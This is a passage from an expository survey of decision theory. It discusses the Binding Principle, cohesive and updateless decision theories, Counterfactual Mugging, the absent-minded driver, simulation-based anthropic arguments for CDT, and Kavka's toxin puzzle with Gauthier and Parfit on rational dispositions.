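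Frank Arntzenius proposed another case in which EDT does worse. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win that bet. A CDT agent ignores her because her prediction doesn't affect the game. It backs the Yankees every time and expects to gain 9 × $1 − 1 × $2 = $7.

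An EDT agent backs the Red Sox whether the predictor says it will win or lose its bet, because it would rather win $2 than $1 and would rather lose $1 than $2. It therefore expects to lose $7 over the series. If it could bind itself before hearing from the predictor, it would commit to the Yankees and do as well as the CDT agent.

However, binding doesn't help a CDT agent if the predictor in Newcomb's problem made her prediction before the agent was born, because no commitment can influence that prediction. The Binding Principle would therefore remove the two counterexamples to EDT but leave Newcomb's problem as a counterexample to CDT.

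Someone might object that an EDT agent can end up poor too. If it knows from the start that the closed box is empty, it will take both boxes and stay poor even if it can bind itself. Meacham replies that this agent never expected one-boxing to make it rich, whereas the original argument was about agents who can see in advance that one-boxing pays and then take both boxes anyway.

*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes another case, involving choices over time, in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. A defender of EDT who relied on the Binding Principle would have to show that binding removes the loss in this case too. Weatherson thinks comparisons of earnings show little, because for almost any two theories there are cases where the first does better on average.

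The principle makes it easier to defend CDT against the objection that it does not recommend itself. CDT fails to recommend itself in Satan's Apple, and EDT fails to recommend itself when the boxes are transparent. But if the agent can bind itself, following either theory includes making the commitment, so no rival strategy scores higher. The same defence would cover a CDT agent that wants to become a one-boxer before a prediction. If it could bind itself in time, it would get the million without abandoning CDT.

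CDT's critics also object that it makes some decisions unstable. In the Death in Damascus case, Death has an appointment with a man in either Damascus or Aleppo, set weeks ago using a reliable prediction of where he will be. The man dies if he goes to that city. If he decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think Death is waiting there, so CDT favours Damascus. If he decides on Damascus, CDT favours Aleppo for the same reason. Gibbard and Harper attributed the strangeness to the case rather than the theory. The man's behaviour isn't odd, since he still goes to one city or the other.

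His behaviour does become odd in a variant that Meacham takes from Reed Richter. The man is between the cities, an hour from each, with five hours left before nightfall, when jackals will eat anyone still in the desert. He is tired and thirsty, and he decides one step at a time. As he walks towards Aleppo he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he turns back. The same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He wanders for four hours, until he has to make for the nearer city, and he could have foreseen this. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk straight there, so this result would also be excusable under the Binding Principle.

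### The case against the principle

Meacham thinks the principle is mistaken and compares it to an earlier defence of CDT that relied on mixed acts. A mixed act leaves the choice to chance, for example by tossing a coin to decide between Damascus and Aleppo. If Death can't predict the coin, the man has a 50% chance of surviving. Some causalists concluded that unstable decisions are not a flaw in CDT, because they arise only for agents who can't perform mixed acts.

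But a man with an unpredictable coin faces a different problem, because he has more options and his opponent can no longer foresee where he will go. We can't infer from a theory's advice to him what it would advise a man without a coin. Mixed acts are useful, but that doesn't excuse a theory's bad advice to people who can't perform them. Omniscience would be useful too, and nobody thinks that excuses a theory's bad advice to ignorant people.

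Meacham says the same of binding. Eve would be in a different situation if she had extra acts available, so saying that she would have been all right if she could bind herself is only a claim about that other situation. He accepts the weaker claim that a theory isn't at fault for a bad result if *no* theory could avoid it without binding. But some theories do keep Eve in Eden without binding, so the weaker claim can't be used to defend CDT.

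This argument works against the Binding Principle, but it doesn't settle whether Eve is irrational. Arntzenius and colleagues could give up the principle and still say that each of her choices was the best available to her. Meacham himself counts her loss only as a mark against standard decision theory, which may still be the best theory overall.

### Cohesive decision theory

To show that a theory can keep Eve in Eden, Meacham constructs one that prescribes the acts an agent would have bound itself to if it had been able to. He calls it cohesive decision theory. It scores a comprehensive strategy *CS* by

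$$CoEU(CS) = \sum_i ic(w_i : CS) \cdot iu(w_i)$$

Here *ic* and *iu* are the agent's initial credences and utilities, and the colon can be read causally or evidentially, as in the formula for ordinary expected utility. The agent finds a strategy with the highest score and performs the act that strategy prescribes in its present situation. Updateless decision theory selects policies in much the same way.

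Accepting the first hundred pieces and refusing the rest scores almost 1 for Eve, while accepting every piece scores −9. No strategy is best, because stopping one piece later always scores slightly higher, so Meacham lets agents choose any strategy that scores close enough to the upper limit. Eve may therefore stop, but she doesn't have to. Under the theories of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, she can be obliged to stop, but only if she planned to earlier. Cohesive decision theory requires no earlier plan or willpower.

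People have objected to Meacham, much as MacAskill objected to Demski, that an agent shouldn't act on its initial credences once it has learned more. Meacham, like Demski, answers that a strategy can take account of what the agent learns. If the complaint is that a reasonable agent maximises expected utility by its current credences, anyone making it is assuming that standard decision theory is correct. Meacham thinks a decision theory should be judged by whether its prescriptions are intuitively right.

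The theory must also specify which credences count as initial. Meacham considers using the first credences the agent ever had, but finds this choice arbitrary. He prefers something like "ur-priors", the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. Another possibility is to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

Whether the theory uses the agent's first credences or ur-priors can change what the agent should do. Suppose again that an agent begins life knowing that the closed box is empty. If the evidential version of the theory uses its first credences, taking both boxes ranks higher, because one-boxing would bring it nothing. If it uses ur-priors, which don't include that knowledge, a one-boxing strategy is evidence that the agent will probably get a million dollars, so the agent should take only the empty box and leave the thousand dollars.

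Cohesive decision theory in this form depends on the agent's past as well as its present state, so it falls outside the class of rules to which Meacham restricted the Binding Principle. He therefore offers a second version that uses only current credences and utilities:

$$CoEU_2(CS) = \sum_i cr(ic_i) \sum_j ic_i(w_j : CS) \cdot u(w_j)$$

Because the agent may be unsure what its initial credences were, it calculates a strategy's value under each possibility *ic*ᵢ and averages the results, weighting each by its current credence *cr*(*ic*ᵢ). It uses its current utilities *u* in place of its initial ones.

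Eve can stop under both versions, but the versions differ for Ulysses. At the first node, he should take the short route under both, since "short route, then sail on" scores 2. After the song, the original version still uses his initial utilities, so under it he should sail on. The second version uses the utilities the song has given him, so under it he should steer for the rocks. That outcome scores −10 by his initial utilities, whereas under standard decision theory he would have taken the long route and scored 0.

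Meacham mentions a similar problem for both versions. A woman with a drinking problem enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to give in and drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so both versions recommend going, even though she will probably drink once she is there. He also considers it counterintuitive that the evidential version recommends taking only one box when both are transparent.

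A further version coordinates different agents as well as one agent at different times. It assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent and ranks these assignments using shared ur-priors. Each agent should then do its part in the best assignment. This version would let Eve's advisors stop recommending pieces after some finite number. Arntzenius and colleagues' comparison of Eve to a group of advisors doesn't by itself show that her loss was unavoidable, since a theory can apply to groups too.

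### Sequences that CDT approves one step at a time

Eve's loss requires infinitely many choices, but Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, has constructed a case with only two. He uses it to challenge a principle behind two-boxing that forbids an act if the agent knows that some identifiable alternative would leave it better off. According to Weirich's (2015) review of Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed holds that anyone who accepts this principle for single acts must also accept it for sequences of acts.

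In his Newcomb Insurance case, the transparent box is empty and the closed box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing inside the closed box, the agent must bet on whether she foresaw its choice. A bet that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, while a bet that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The table gives the total payoffs.

| Choice and bet | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
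|---|---|---|
| One box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The agent is almost certain that the predictor is right, so at the second stage CDT recommends betting on her. The agent can foresee this at the first stage, so it should take one box if it thinks she predicted one-boxing, for $125 rather than $25, and two boxes if it thinks she predicted two-boxing, for $25 rather than −$75. But whichever it does, making the opposite choice of boxes and the opposite bet would have paid $50 more, whatever she predicted.

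Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, traces losses of this kind to how CDT treats evidence. CDT ignores what the agent's choice of boxes indicates about the prediction while the agent is choosing, but the agent then uses that same evidence to decide how to bet. An EDT agent takes one box and also bets on the predictor, but it never accepted the principle that rules out this sequence.

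Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, replies that the principle shouldn't extend to sequences. An agent directly controls only its present act, so it should make the most of its present decision and treat its future acts like those of another person. Two players who defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would both have done better by cooperating, but neither could bring that about alone. Weirich gives a similar answer, distinguishing an agent's direct control over an act from its indirect control over a sequence.

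A causalist can use this reply to reject the principle for sequences. But players in a Prisoner's Dilemma want different things, whereas Ahmed's agent wants the same thing at both stages and learns nothing new about the world in between. Schwarz agrees that this is puzzling. His explanation is that a plan for both stages assumes control over both choices at once, which the agent doesn't have.

Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, changes the case so that binding harms the agent. The agent can now toss a coin to choose the boxes, and the predictor can't foresee the result. Schwarz also favours a version of CDT on which an agent should pick the best of the choices it could settle on without wanting to change its mind. If the agent chooses one stage at a time, it can settle on one-boxing, bet on the predictor and get $125.

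If the agent could commit to a whole plan, it couldn't settle on that plan. Intending to take one box would convince it that the $100 was there, and taking both boxes and betting against the predictor would then look $50 better. The only plan it can settle on is to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. An agent that can bind itself shouldn't do so here. Arntzenius and colleagues' advice that rational people should welcome the power to bind themselves therefore has exceptions when a predictor responds to the agent's intentions.

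A commenter on Schwarz's post, Dmitri, described a case that is harder for CDT to handle. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next box in a cycle (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has foreseen which box the agent will end up with. The predictor has left that box empty, put $100 in the next box in the cycle, and put a bill for $100 in the one after that.

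Suppose the agent picks A, and let *x* be its credence that it will keep A. Under CDT, keeping A is worth 100*x* − 100, and swapping it for B is worth 100*x* − 60. Swapping looks $40 better whatever *x* is, so the agent pays to swap. The predictor foresaw that the agent would end up with B, so B is empty and the agent has lost $60. It could have picked B at the start and kept it for free. Schwarz thought his view might avoid this result if the agent chose its first box at random and the predictor couldn't foresee the outcome, but he still found the case worrying.

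*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes one scenario in which a CDT agent loses money in expectation on a single choice, and a second in which the agent is sure to lose money over time. Such losses may not be unique to CDT. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the assumptions about belief behind these charges of inconsistency over time, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar charge.

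## Choosing a policy instead of an action

Agents that choose one act at a time often do better if they can bind themselves beforehand. An agent that follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything can get many of the same benefits without binding itself. Soares and Fallenstein call this policy selection and credit the philosopher David Gauthier with advocating it in 1994. It is one of the two ideas behind updateless decision theory (UDT).

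Suppose an agent has observed *o* and must now act. If it chooses an act directly, it performs

$$a^*(o) = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{w} cr(w : a \mid o) \cdot u(w)$$

If it chooses a policy, it finds

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{w} cr(w : \pi) \cdot u(w)$$

and then performs *π*\*(*o*), the act that this policy prescribes for what it has observed. As in Meacham's formula, the colon leaves open what "given" means. The vertical bar means that the agent has updated its credences on *o*. An agent that chooses a policy doesn't use *o* to rank its options. It uses *o* only at the end, to look up its act.

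The policy formula doesn't depend on when, or whether, the agent committed. A CDT agent that rewrites itself gains only what the rewrite can still cause, so the timing of the rewrite matters. An agent that chooses policies can first hear of the predictor while standing in front of the boxes, do the calculation there, and act as if it had committed long before. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a practical advantage, since commitments take foresight and can cost money. But the agent has to rank policies using credences that leave out what it has just seen.

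In most situations the two methods agree. Let *V*(*a*, *o*) be the expected utility of doing *a* after observing *o*. If the policy affects neither how likely each observation is nor what an act is worth after it, the value of a policy is

$$\sum_{o} cr(o) \cdot V(\pi(o), o)$$

The agent maximises this sum by maximising each term separately, that is, by taking the best action after each observation. The methods can differ if the policy affects what the agent is likely to see, or if what it would do after one observation affects its payoff after another. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent choosing policies can always act as if it were conditioning on its observations, because that policy is one of its options. It therefore never does worse than an agent that conditions, judged by its credences before the observation.

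### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in box B if she predicts that the agent would take only B if it saw that B was full. The agent can see B full or empty and can take one box or both, so it has four policies. The table gives their expected payoffs if the predictor is right 99% of the time.

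| If B is full | If B is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only B | Take only B | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | $10,010 |

The best policy is to leave the thousand when the million is there and take it otherwise. An agent that chooses acts rather than policies takes both boxes whatever it sees. This holds for EDT as well as CDT, because an agent that can already see the money learns nothing more about it from its own choice. An agent that always takes both boxes sees a full box 1% of the time, compared with 99% for an agent with the best policy.

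Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an EDT agent would pay to be blindfolded. If the predictor took the blindfold into account, the agent would face the ordinary Newcomb problem, take one box and expect $990,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. An agent that chooses policies would rather see the boxes. Seeing them is worth $10 on average, because the agent can take the $1,000 when the predictor has wrongly left B empty.

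In some versions, the predictor fills B if she foresees that the agent will in fact take one box. An agent could then make every prediction false by taking both boxes when B is full and only B when it is empty. Meacham handles this by forbidding such policies. MacDermott and colleagues prefer Drescher's rule, under which she forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, because that forecast can be correct even if the agent never sees one.

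### Counterfactual Mugging

In Counterfactual Mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009, the two methods lead to different choices even though the agent's policy doesn't affect what it is likely to see. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, provided she predicts that it would have paid on tails. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed tails.

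An agent that chooses an act compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses. CDT and EDT again agree. Paying would be evidence that the agent would have received $10,000 on heads, but the coin didn't land heads. An agent that chooses a policy compares the two policies from before the toss. With a perfect predictor, paying on tails is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \$10{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times \$100 = \$4{,}950$$

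and refusing is worth nothing, so the agent pays.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If she is right with probability *r* whichever policy the agent has, paying is better when *r* exceeds 0.505. Lewis's formula for Newcomb's problem gives the same threshold when the prizes are in a ratio of 1 to 100. The result also depends on the agent's initial credence that the coin will land heads. If that had been below 1 in 101, refusing would have been the best policy.

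Paying the mugger is harder to accept than one-boxing with transparent boxes. An agent that sees a full box and leaves the $1,000 still gets $1 million, while an agent that pays after tails loses $100 and knows when it pays that it will never get the $10,000.

### The absent-minded driver

The two methods can differ even if nobody predicts anything. In a problem that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, an absent-minded driver is on a road with two junctions that look the same. At each, he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. Turning off at the first junction is worth 0 to him, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

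Since he observes the same thing at both junctions, his policy has to be the same at both. Always turning off is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, but he can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability *p* at each junction, his expected payoff is

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

The expected payoff changes at the rate 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which yields an expected payoff of 4/3.

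Now suppose he reaches a junction and reconsiders. Let *α* be his credence that it is the first one. If it is, using *p* from here on is worth 4*p* − 3*p*². If it is the second, using *p* is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. A natural calculation is to choose the *p* that maximises

$$\alpha(4p - 3p^2) + (1-\alpha)(4 - 3p)$$

On an average trip he is at the first junction once and at the second *p* times, so it seems that *α* should be 1/(1 + *p*). He holds *α* fixed while he compares values of *p*, but *α* has to match the *p* he settles on. The rate of change is then (4 − 9*p*)/(1 + *p*), which is zero at *p* = 4/9. Judged before the trip, continuing with probability 4/9 is worth only about 1.19.

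The driver can't keep to his original plan if he reasons this way. If he set out intending to use 2/3, his *α* is 3/5, and the calculation gives 1/3. Once he intends to use 1/3, his *α* rises to 3/4, and the calculation gives 1/2. As he repeats the calculation, the result approaches 4/9.

The calculation goes wrong by counting the second junction twice. The value of *p* at the first junction already includes what he will do at the second, and the other term counts that choice again. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied to Piccione and Rubinstein that a driver at one junction controls only what he does there. Suppose, then, that he takes it as fixed that he continues with probability *q* at the other junction. Continuing now is worth 4 − 3*q* if he is at the first junction and 1 if he is at the second. Turning off is worth 0 or 4. With *α* = 1/(1 + *q*), continuing is better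 by

$$\alpha(4 - 3q) - 3(1-\alpha) = \frac{4 - 6q}{1 + q}$$

This is zero at *q* = 2/3. If he expects to continue less often than that, continuing looks better, and if he expects to continue more often, turning off looks better. So he can settle only on 2/3, which is also the best plan.

The result depends on his beliefs about where he is. If he gave each junction a credence of 1/2 whatever his policy, he would settle on continuing with probability 1/3. Before the trip, that policy is worth 1, the same as never turning off. If he instead gives the first junction a credence of 1/(1 + *q*), his expected gain from continuing rather than turning off is (4 − 6*q*)/(1 + *q*). The numerator is the rate at which the value of the whole policy changes with *q*. At a junction, he therefore prefers to continue exactly when a higher *q* would have improved his plan.

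### Separating the decision from the rule behind it

An agent can change what it chooses (an act or a policy) or how it works out what would happen under each option. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish these changes using mechanised causal graphs, which contain ordinary variables such as the decision *D*, the prediction *P* and the payoff *U*. Each ordinary variable has a mechanism variable, which sets how it responds to the ordinary variables that feed into it. The decision's mechanism variable, *D̃*, is the agent's decision rule, which is its policy in a problem with one decision.

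In the graph of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the rule *D̃* to the decision *D*, and another runs from *D̃* to the mechanism of the prediction *P*. When the boxes are transparent, an arrow also runs from *P* to *D*, because the agent sees what the predictor did before deciding. Having the prediction depend on the rule rather than the decision avoids a loop between *P* and *D*, which these graphs don't allow.

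An EDT agent conditions on *D* and a CDT agent intervenes on it, as in the ordinary problem, but both now also condition on the observation. An FDT agent intervenes on *D̃* and doesn't condition on its observation. Its intervention changes the payoff through both the decision and the prediction, and it counts both effects even after seeing a full box.

MacDermott and colleagues call a theory updateless if the agent chooses a rule without conditioning on what it has observed, and updateful if the agent chooses a decision after conditioning on its observations. They get six theories by combining this distinction with three ways of working out what would happen: conditioning, intervening in a graph of physical causes, and intervening in a graph that also includes logical dependence.

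| Theory | Calculation | Transparent boxes | Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on *D* and the observation | Take both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervene on *D*, condition on the observation | Take both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | As CDT, but in the logical graph | Take both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Condition on *D̃* | Take one | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Intervene on *D̃* | Take one | Defect |
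| FDT | As updateless CDT, but in the logical graph | Take one | Cooperate |

The results in the transparent boxes column depend only on whether the agent is updateless, and those in the copy column depend only on how the agent works out what would happen. Choosing a policy isn't enough for cooperation, since updateless CDT chooses one and still defects against its copy. In the physical causal graph, the output of the agent's code is separate from the output of its copy's, so intervening on the agent's rule leaves the copy's unchanged. In the logical graph, an intervention changes the output of the shared code wherever it runs. Being updateless makes no difference in this dilemma because neither player observes anything before moving.

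Choosing a policy is also not enough if the agent still conditions on what it has seen. Suppose an agent facing Counterfactual Mugging updates on seeing tails, then compares the policies of paying and refusing. It now gives heads zero probability, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. It refuses, just as it would if it were choosing an act. MacDermott and colleagues therefore prefer the term "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

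Updateless CDT takes one box in these graphs because they include an arrow from the rule the agent intervenes on to the predictor. That arrow would be missing if the predictor had worked from older code that no change to the rule can now affect. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar point about blackmail, saying that an updateless CDT agent refuses to pay in Counterfactual Blackmail but still pays in Retro Blackmail. To fix this, they turn to logical dependence, UDT's other idea.

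Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT differs slightly from the one in the table. Their agent intervenes on the output of its decision function for the input it has received, rather than on the whole policy. A different observation would lead it to intervene on a different output, but it doesn't condition on what it observes. They prefer a version that compares whole policies, which they say gives different results in some problems with several agents.

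Agents that follow different theories also need different evidence. An EDT agent can learn what it needs by watching similar agents make the same decision. A CDT agent needs results from an experiment that assigns acts at random, in a way no predictor could have foreseen. An updateless CDT agent needs a similar experiment that assigns decision rules instead of acts. MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment, even in principle, that would show what follows from a logical intervention, so an FDT agent has no established way to learn what it needs. They suggest updateless EDT as a probable substitute, because it requires only observed correlations. They think it differs from FDT only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

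### A causal agent that may be inside the prediction

Updatelessness requires an agent to set aside what it has observed. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study whether an agent could keep CDT and updating and still follow the policy that was best ex ante, by changing its beliefs about where it is. Newcomb's predictor might make her forecast by simulating the agent. The simulated agent would have the same experiences as the real one, so an agent facing the boxes can't be sure which it is.

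Suppose it gives each possibility a credence of one half. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

$$0.5 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times \$1{,}000 = \$499{,}500$$

and CDT recommends it. Any credence in being simulated above 1 in 1,001 would be enough. The calculation assumes that a simulated agent cares about how much money the real one gets. It also differs from FDT's reasoning. Wherever this agent is, it affects either the prediction or the real choice, whereas an FDT agent treats its decision as settling both.

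The same idea works when the agent can see the outcome. In Counterfactual Mugging, suppose the predictor simulates the agent's response to tails only if the coin lands heads. An agent that seems to see tails is then equally likely to be the real agent after tails or a simulation after heads. Paying costs $100 in the real case and earns $10,000 in the simulated case, so it is worth $4,950 on average, the same as its ex ante value. Soares and Fallenstein had remarked that an agent choosing policies acts, in a sense, as if it couldn't tell whether it was making a real observation or was part of someone's prediction, and in this case the agent really can't tell.

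If the predictor is less reliable, the agent needs a rule for dividing its credence. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, she tosses a coin. On heads she fills the box at random, and on tails she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. She is right 75% of the time. The agent could be the real one after heads, the real one after tails, or the simulation after tails. Under a rule called Generalised Thirding, its credence in being in a situation *s* is

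$$P(s) = \frac{E[\#(s)]}{\sum_{s'} E[\#(s')]}$$

where #(*s*) is the number of times that the situation occurs. Each of the three occurs half a time on average, so each gets a credence of 1/3. A rival rule, halfing, keeps the coin's chances at one half and gives the simulation a credence of only 1/4. CDT recommends one-boxing under both rules, but in general they can lead to different choices.

The absent-minded driver's credence of 1/(1 + *q*) also comes from Generalised Thirding, and Piccione and Rubinstein proved a general result for problems like his. If everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent, then CDT with Generalised Thirding permits any policy that is best ex ante. It permits a policy when an agent that expects to follow that policy everywhere else would not, by its own causal estimate, do better by departing from it here. The result holds because,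 under Generalised Thirding, the causal value of an act is proportional to the rate at which the whole policy improves as the agent shifts probability towards that act, and at the best policy no small shift is an improvement.

### When the best policy can be recovered

Predictors and similar agents usually aren't exact copies, so Cooper and colleagues let them depend on the agent in other ways. In their main example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who takes a drug that erases her memory and has to choose on two separate awakenings. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability

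$$F(p) = \tfrac{1}{6} + 2p^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}p^3$$

Theodora would behave this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea on each awakening, then copied the majority five times out of six and the minority otherwise. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's credence that she is a simulation is 6/7. The best policy ex ante is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, and CDT permits it.

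The table gives Cooper and colleagues' conditions, which concern how others' choices depend on the agent's probabilities.

| How others depend on the agent's policy | Is the ex ante best policy recoverable? |
|---|---|
| A polynomial with no negative coefficients | Yes, by treating them as running a fixed number of simulations |
| Differentiable, meaning that the dependence has a definite rate of change everywhere | Yes, with beliefs that can vary with the policy the agent expects to follow |
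| Continuous, but not differentiable | In the limit, through a series of approximate problems |
| With sudden jumps | Not always |

Another proposed rule, for differentiable cases, involves no simulations. Under this rule, an agent's credence in being another party depends on how often that party acts and on a weight tied to how strongly that party's behaviour responds to the agent's policy.

CDT may also permit much worse policies. In Dorothea's case it permits three, and the table shows their ex ante values.

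| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Ex ante value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The middle policy is the worst one available to her. It passes because the value is flat at that point, so no small change looks like an improvement. A CDT agent with suitable beliefs *may* therefore follow the best policy, but something other than CDT has to lead it to pick that policy.

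With sudden jumps, the best policy can fail the test. Suppose a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if she foresees any chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to the agent, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy believes that the wine is safe. If it is the real agent, drinking looks better by 1. If it is inside the prediction, its choice doesn't affect the payoff, because it expects that the real agent won't drink. So as long as it has some credence in being the real agent, it prefers to drink. Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable theory of self-location avoids this. They call a theory reasonable if, roughly, an agent who follows it gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, believes that its act influences what that copy does,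 and gives no credence to situations that can't arise under its policy.

Their results also require that the agent and those who depend on it can randomise independently. They show this with a variant of Oesterheld and Conitzer's earlier box problems. An agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if the simulation takes neither. If the real agent and the simulation can each toss their own coin, the best policy is to take a box at random, for an average gain of 50 cents. If their choices always match, any box the agent takes is empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But a CDT agent that expects to take neither still pays for a box, because it thinks that a box is worth $1.50 on average if the agent is real, and that its choice makes no difference if it is the simulation.

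The agent must also be willing to think it might be something whose observations differ from its own. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins with differently coloured shoes, each can look down and see which twin she is. If she then rules out being the other twin, CDT tells her to defect, even if the twins always choose alike.

The policy that Cooper and colleagues recover is best by an evidential standard, which evaluates a policy by conditioning on the agent having it. If the predictor based her forecast on the agent's genes, a CDT agent planning at any time after its birth would still want to take both boxes. Their result therefore shows that a causal actor with the right beliefs about where it is can agree with an evidential planner, but not that it agrees with a causal planner.

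Those beliefs are easier to justify if the predictor really does run simulations, because the agent then has ordinary grounds for suspecting that it is in one. If the predictor only reads a questionnaire, it is much less clear why the agent should think that it might be the predictor's forecast. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps an agent should identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does, but a two-boxer has no obvious reason to accept this. Their rule without simulations also allows infinitely many sets of credences for the same problem, all of which permit the same policies. Those credences look more like weights that make the agent's causal reasoning match the choice of a policy than like estimates of where the agent is.

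## Whether to act as one would have committed to act

An agent that chooses policies acts as if it had committed itself in advance. People usually commit themselves by forming intentions or making promises. Since the 1980s, philosophers have argued about whether it is rational to carry out an intention that was worth having but has already served its purpose.

### The toxin and the hitchhiker

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published the best-known example, the toxin puzzle, in 1983. A billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it to be paid, since the money will be in her account hours before she is due to drink and she is free to change her mind. In the table, the money counts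 as 100 and the illness as −10.

| | Intends at midnight to drink | Doesn't intend to drink |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 90 | −10 |
| Doesn't drink | 100 | 0 |

By the afternoon, not drinking is better by 10 in either column. Kavka concluded that a rational person can't win the money. She knows at midnight that she will have no reason to drink, and nobody can intend to do something she is sure she won't do.

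Derek Parfit's hitchhiker faces a similar problem. He is stranded in the desert and will die without a lift. The only driver who passes is an excellent judge of what people will do. She will take him to town if she expects him to pay her $1,000 there, but she can't make him pay. Under both CDT and EDT, he should keep the money when he reaches town, because by then he is safe. If the driver foresees this, she leaves him behind.

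In both cases a person benefits from being disposed to do the act, even though the act itself leaves them worse off. This doesn't settle whether a person can acquire the disposition, or whether the act is rational when the time comes. The hitchhiker may have become honest long before he needed a lift, so he can have the right disposition without any view about whether paying is rational. The woman with the toxin has to form her intention by midnight, and her only reason to form it is the money.

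Kavka argues that people cannot intend to drink the toxin because drinking it would be irrational. His argument therefore applies only to people who reason correctly and know that they will. Someone who wrongly believed that one must always carry out one's intentions could win the million.

### Gauthier and Parfit on rational dispositions

David Gauthier thought that drinking the toxin is rational. He held that deliberation aims to make one's life go as well as possible, and that people's lives go better if they respect their earlier commitments when they deliberate later. In the afternoon, the woman should therefore consider only acts compatible with the intention she sincerely formed at midnight. This rules out not drinking after forming the intention, the outcome worth 100. Her real alternatives were to commit and drink, for 90, or not to commit, for 0. On this view, if it was rational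 to make the commitment, it is also rational to carry it out.

Gauthier later added the condition that carrying out the commitment must still leave the agent better off than if she had never made it. The hitchhiker meets this condition, since being alive and $1,000 poorer is better than dying in the desert. But someone whose threat has failed may not meet it. For example, if she threatened a ruinous lawsuit and her opponent ignored her, suing would leave her worse off than if she had never made the threat, so she should back down.

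Parfit denied that an act is rational just because it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him so irrational for a while that threats no longer influence him. Taking the drug is rational, because the robber now has nothing to gain by hurting anyone, but the man's actions under its influence are still irrational. Parfit called this "rational irrationality", and he would say the same of the hitchhiker, who has good reason to become trustworthy but no self-interested reason to pay.

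A defender of Gauthier can answer that the drugged man isn't deliberating. Parfit's other example avoids this reply. Two people share an island, and one has enslaved the other by threatening to blow them both up. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, which makes threatening him pointless. One day his former master forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up unless the freed man gives him a coconut. The freed man knows that refusing will kill them both. If every act produced by a useful disposition were rational, it would be rational for him to refuse, and Parfit found this absurd.

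Gauthier's added condition would let the man hand over the coconut, since slavery was better than death. However, a master who knew the man followed this condition could expect him to give in and would go on threatening him. The condition suits promises such as the hitchhiker's better than dispositions meant to deter people, because such a disposition deters only if the agent would still act on it after deterrence had failed.

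### Plans, dispositions and early decisions

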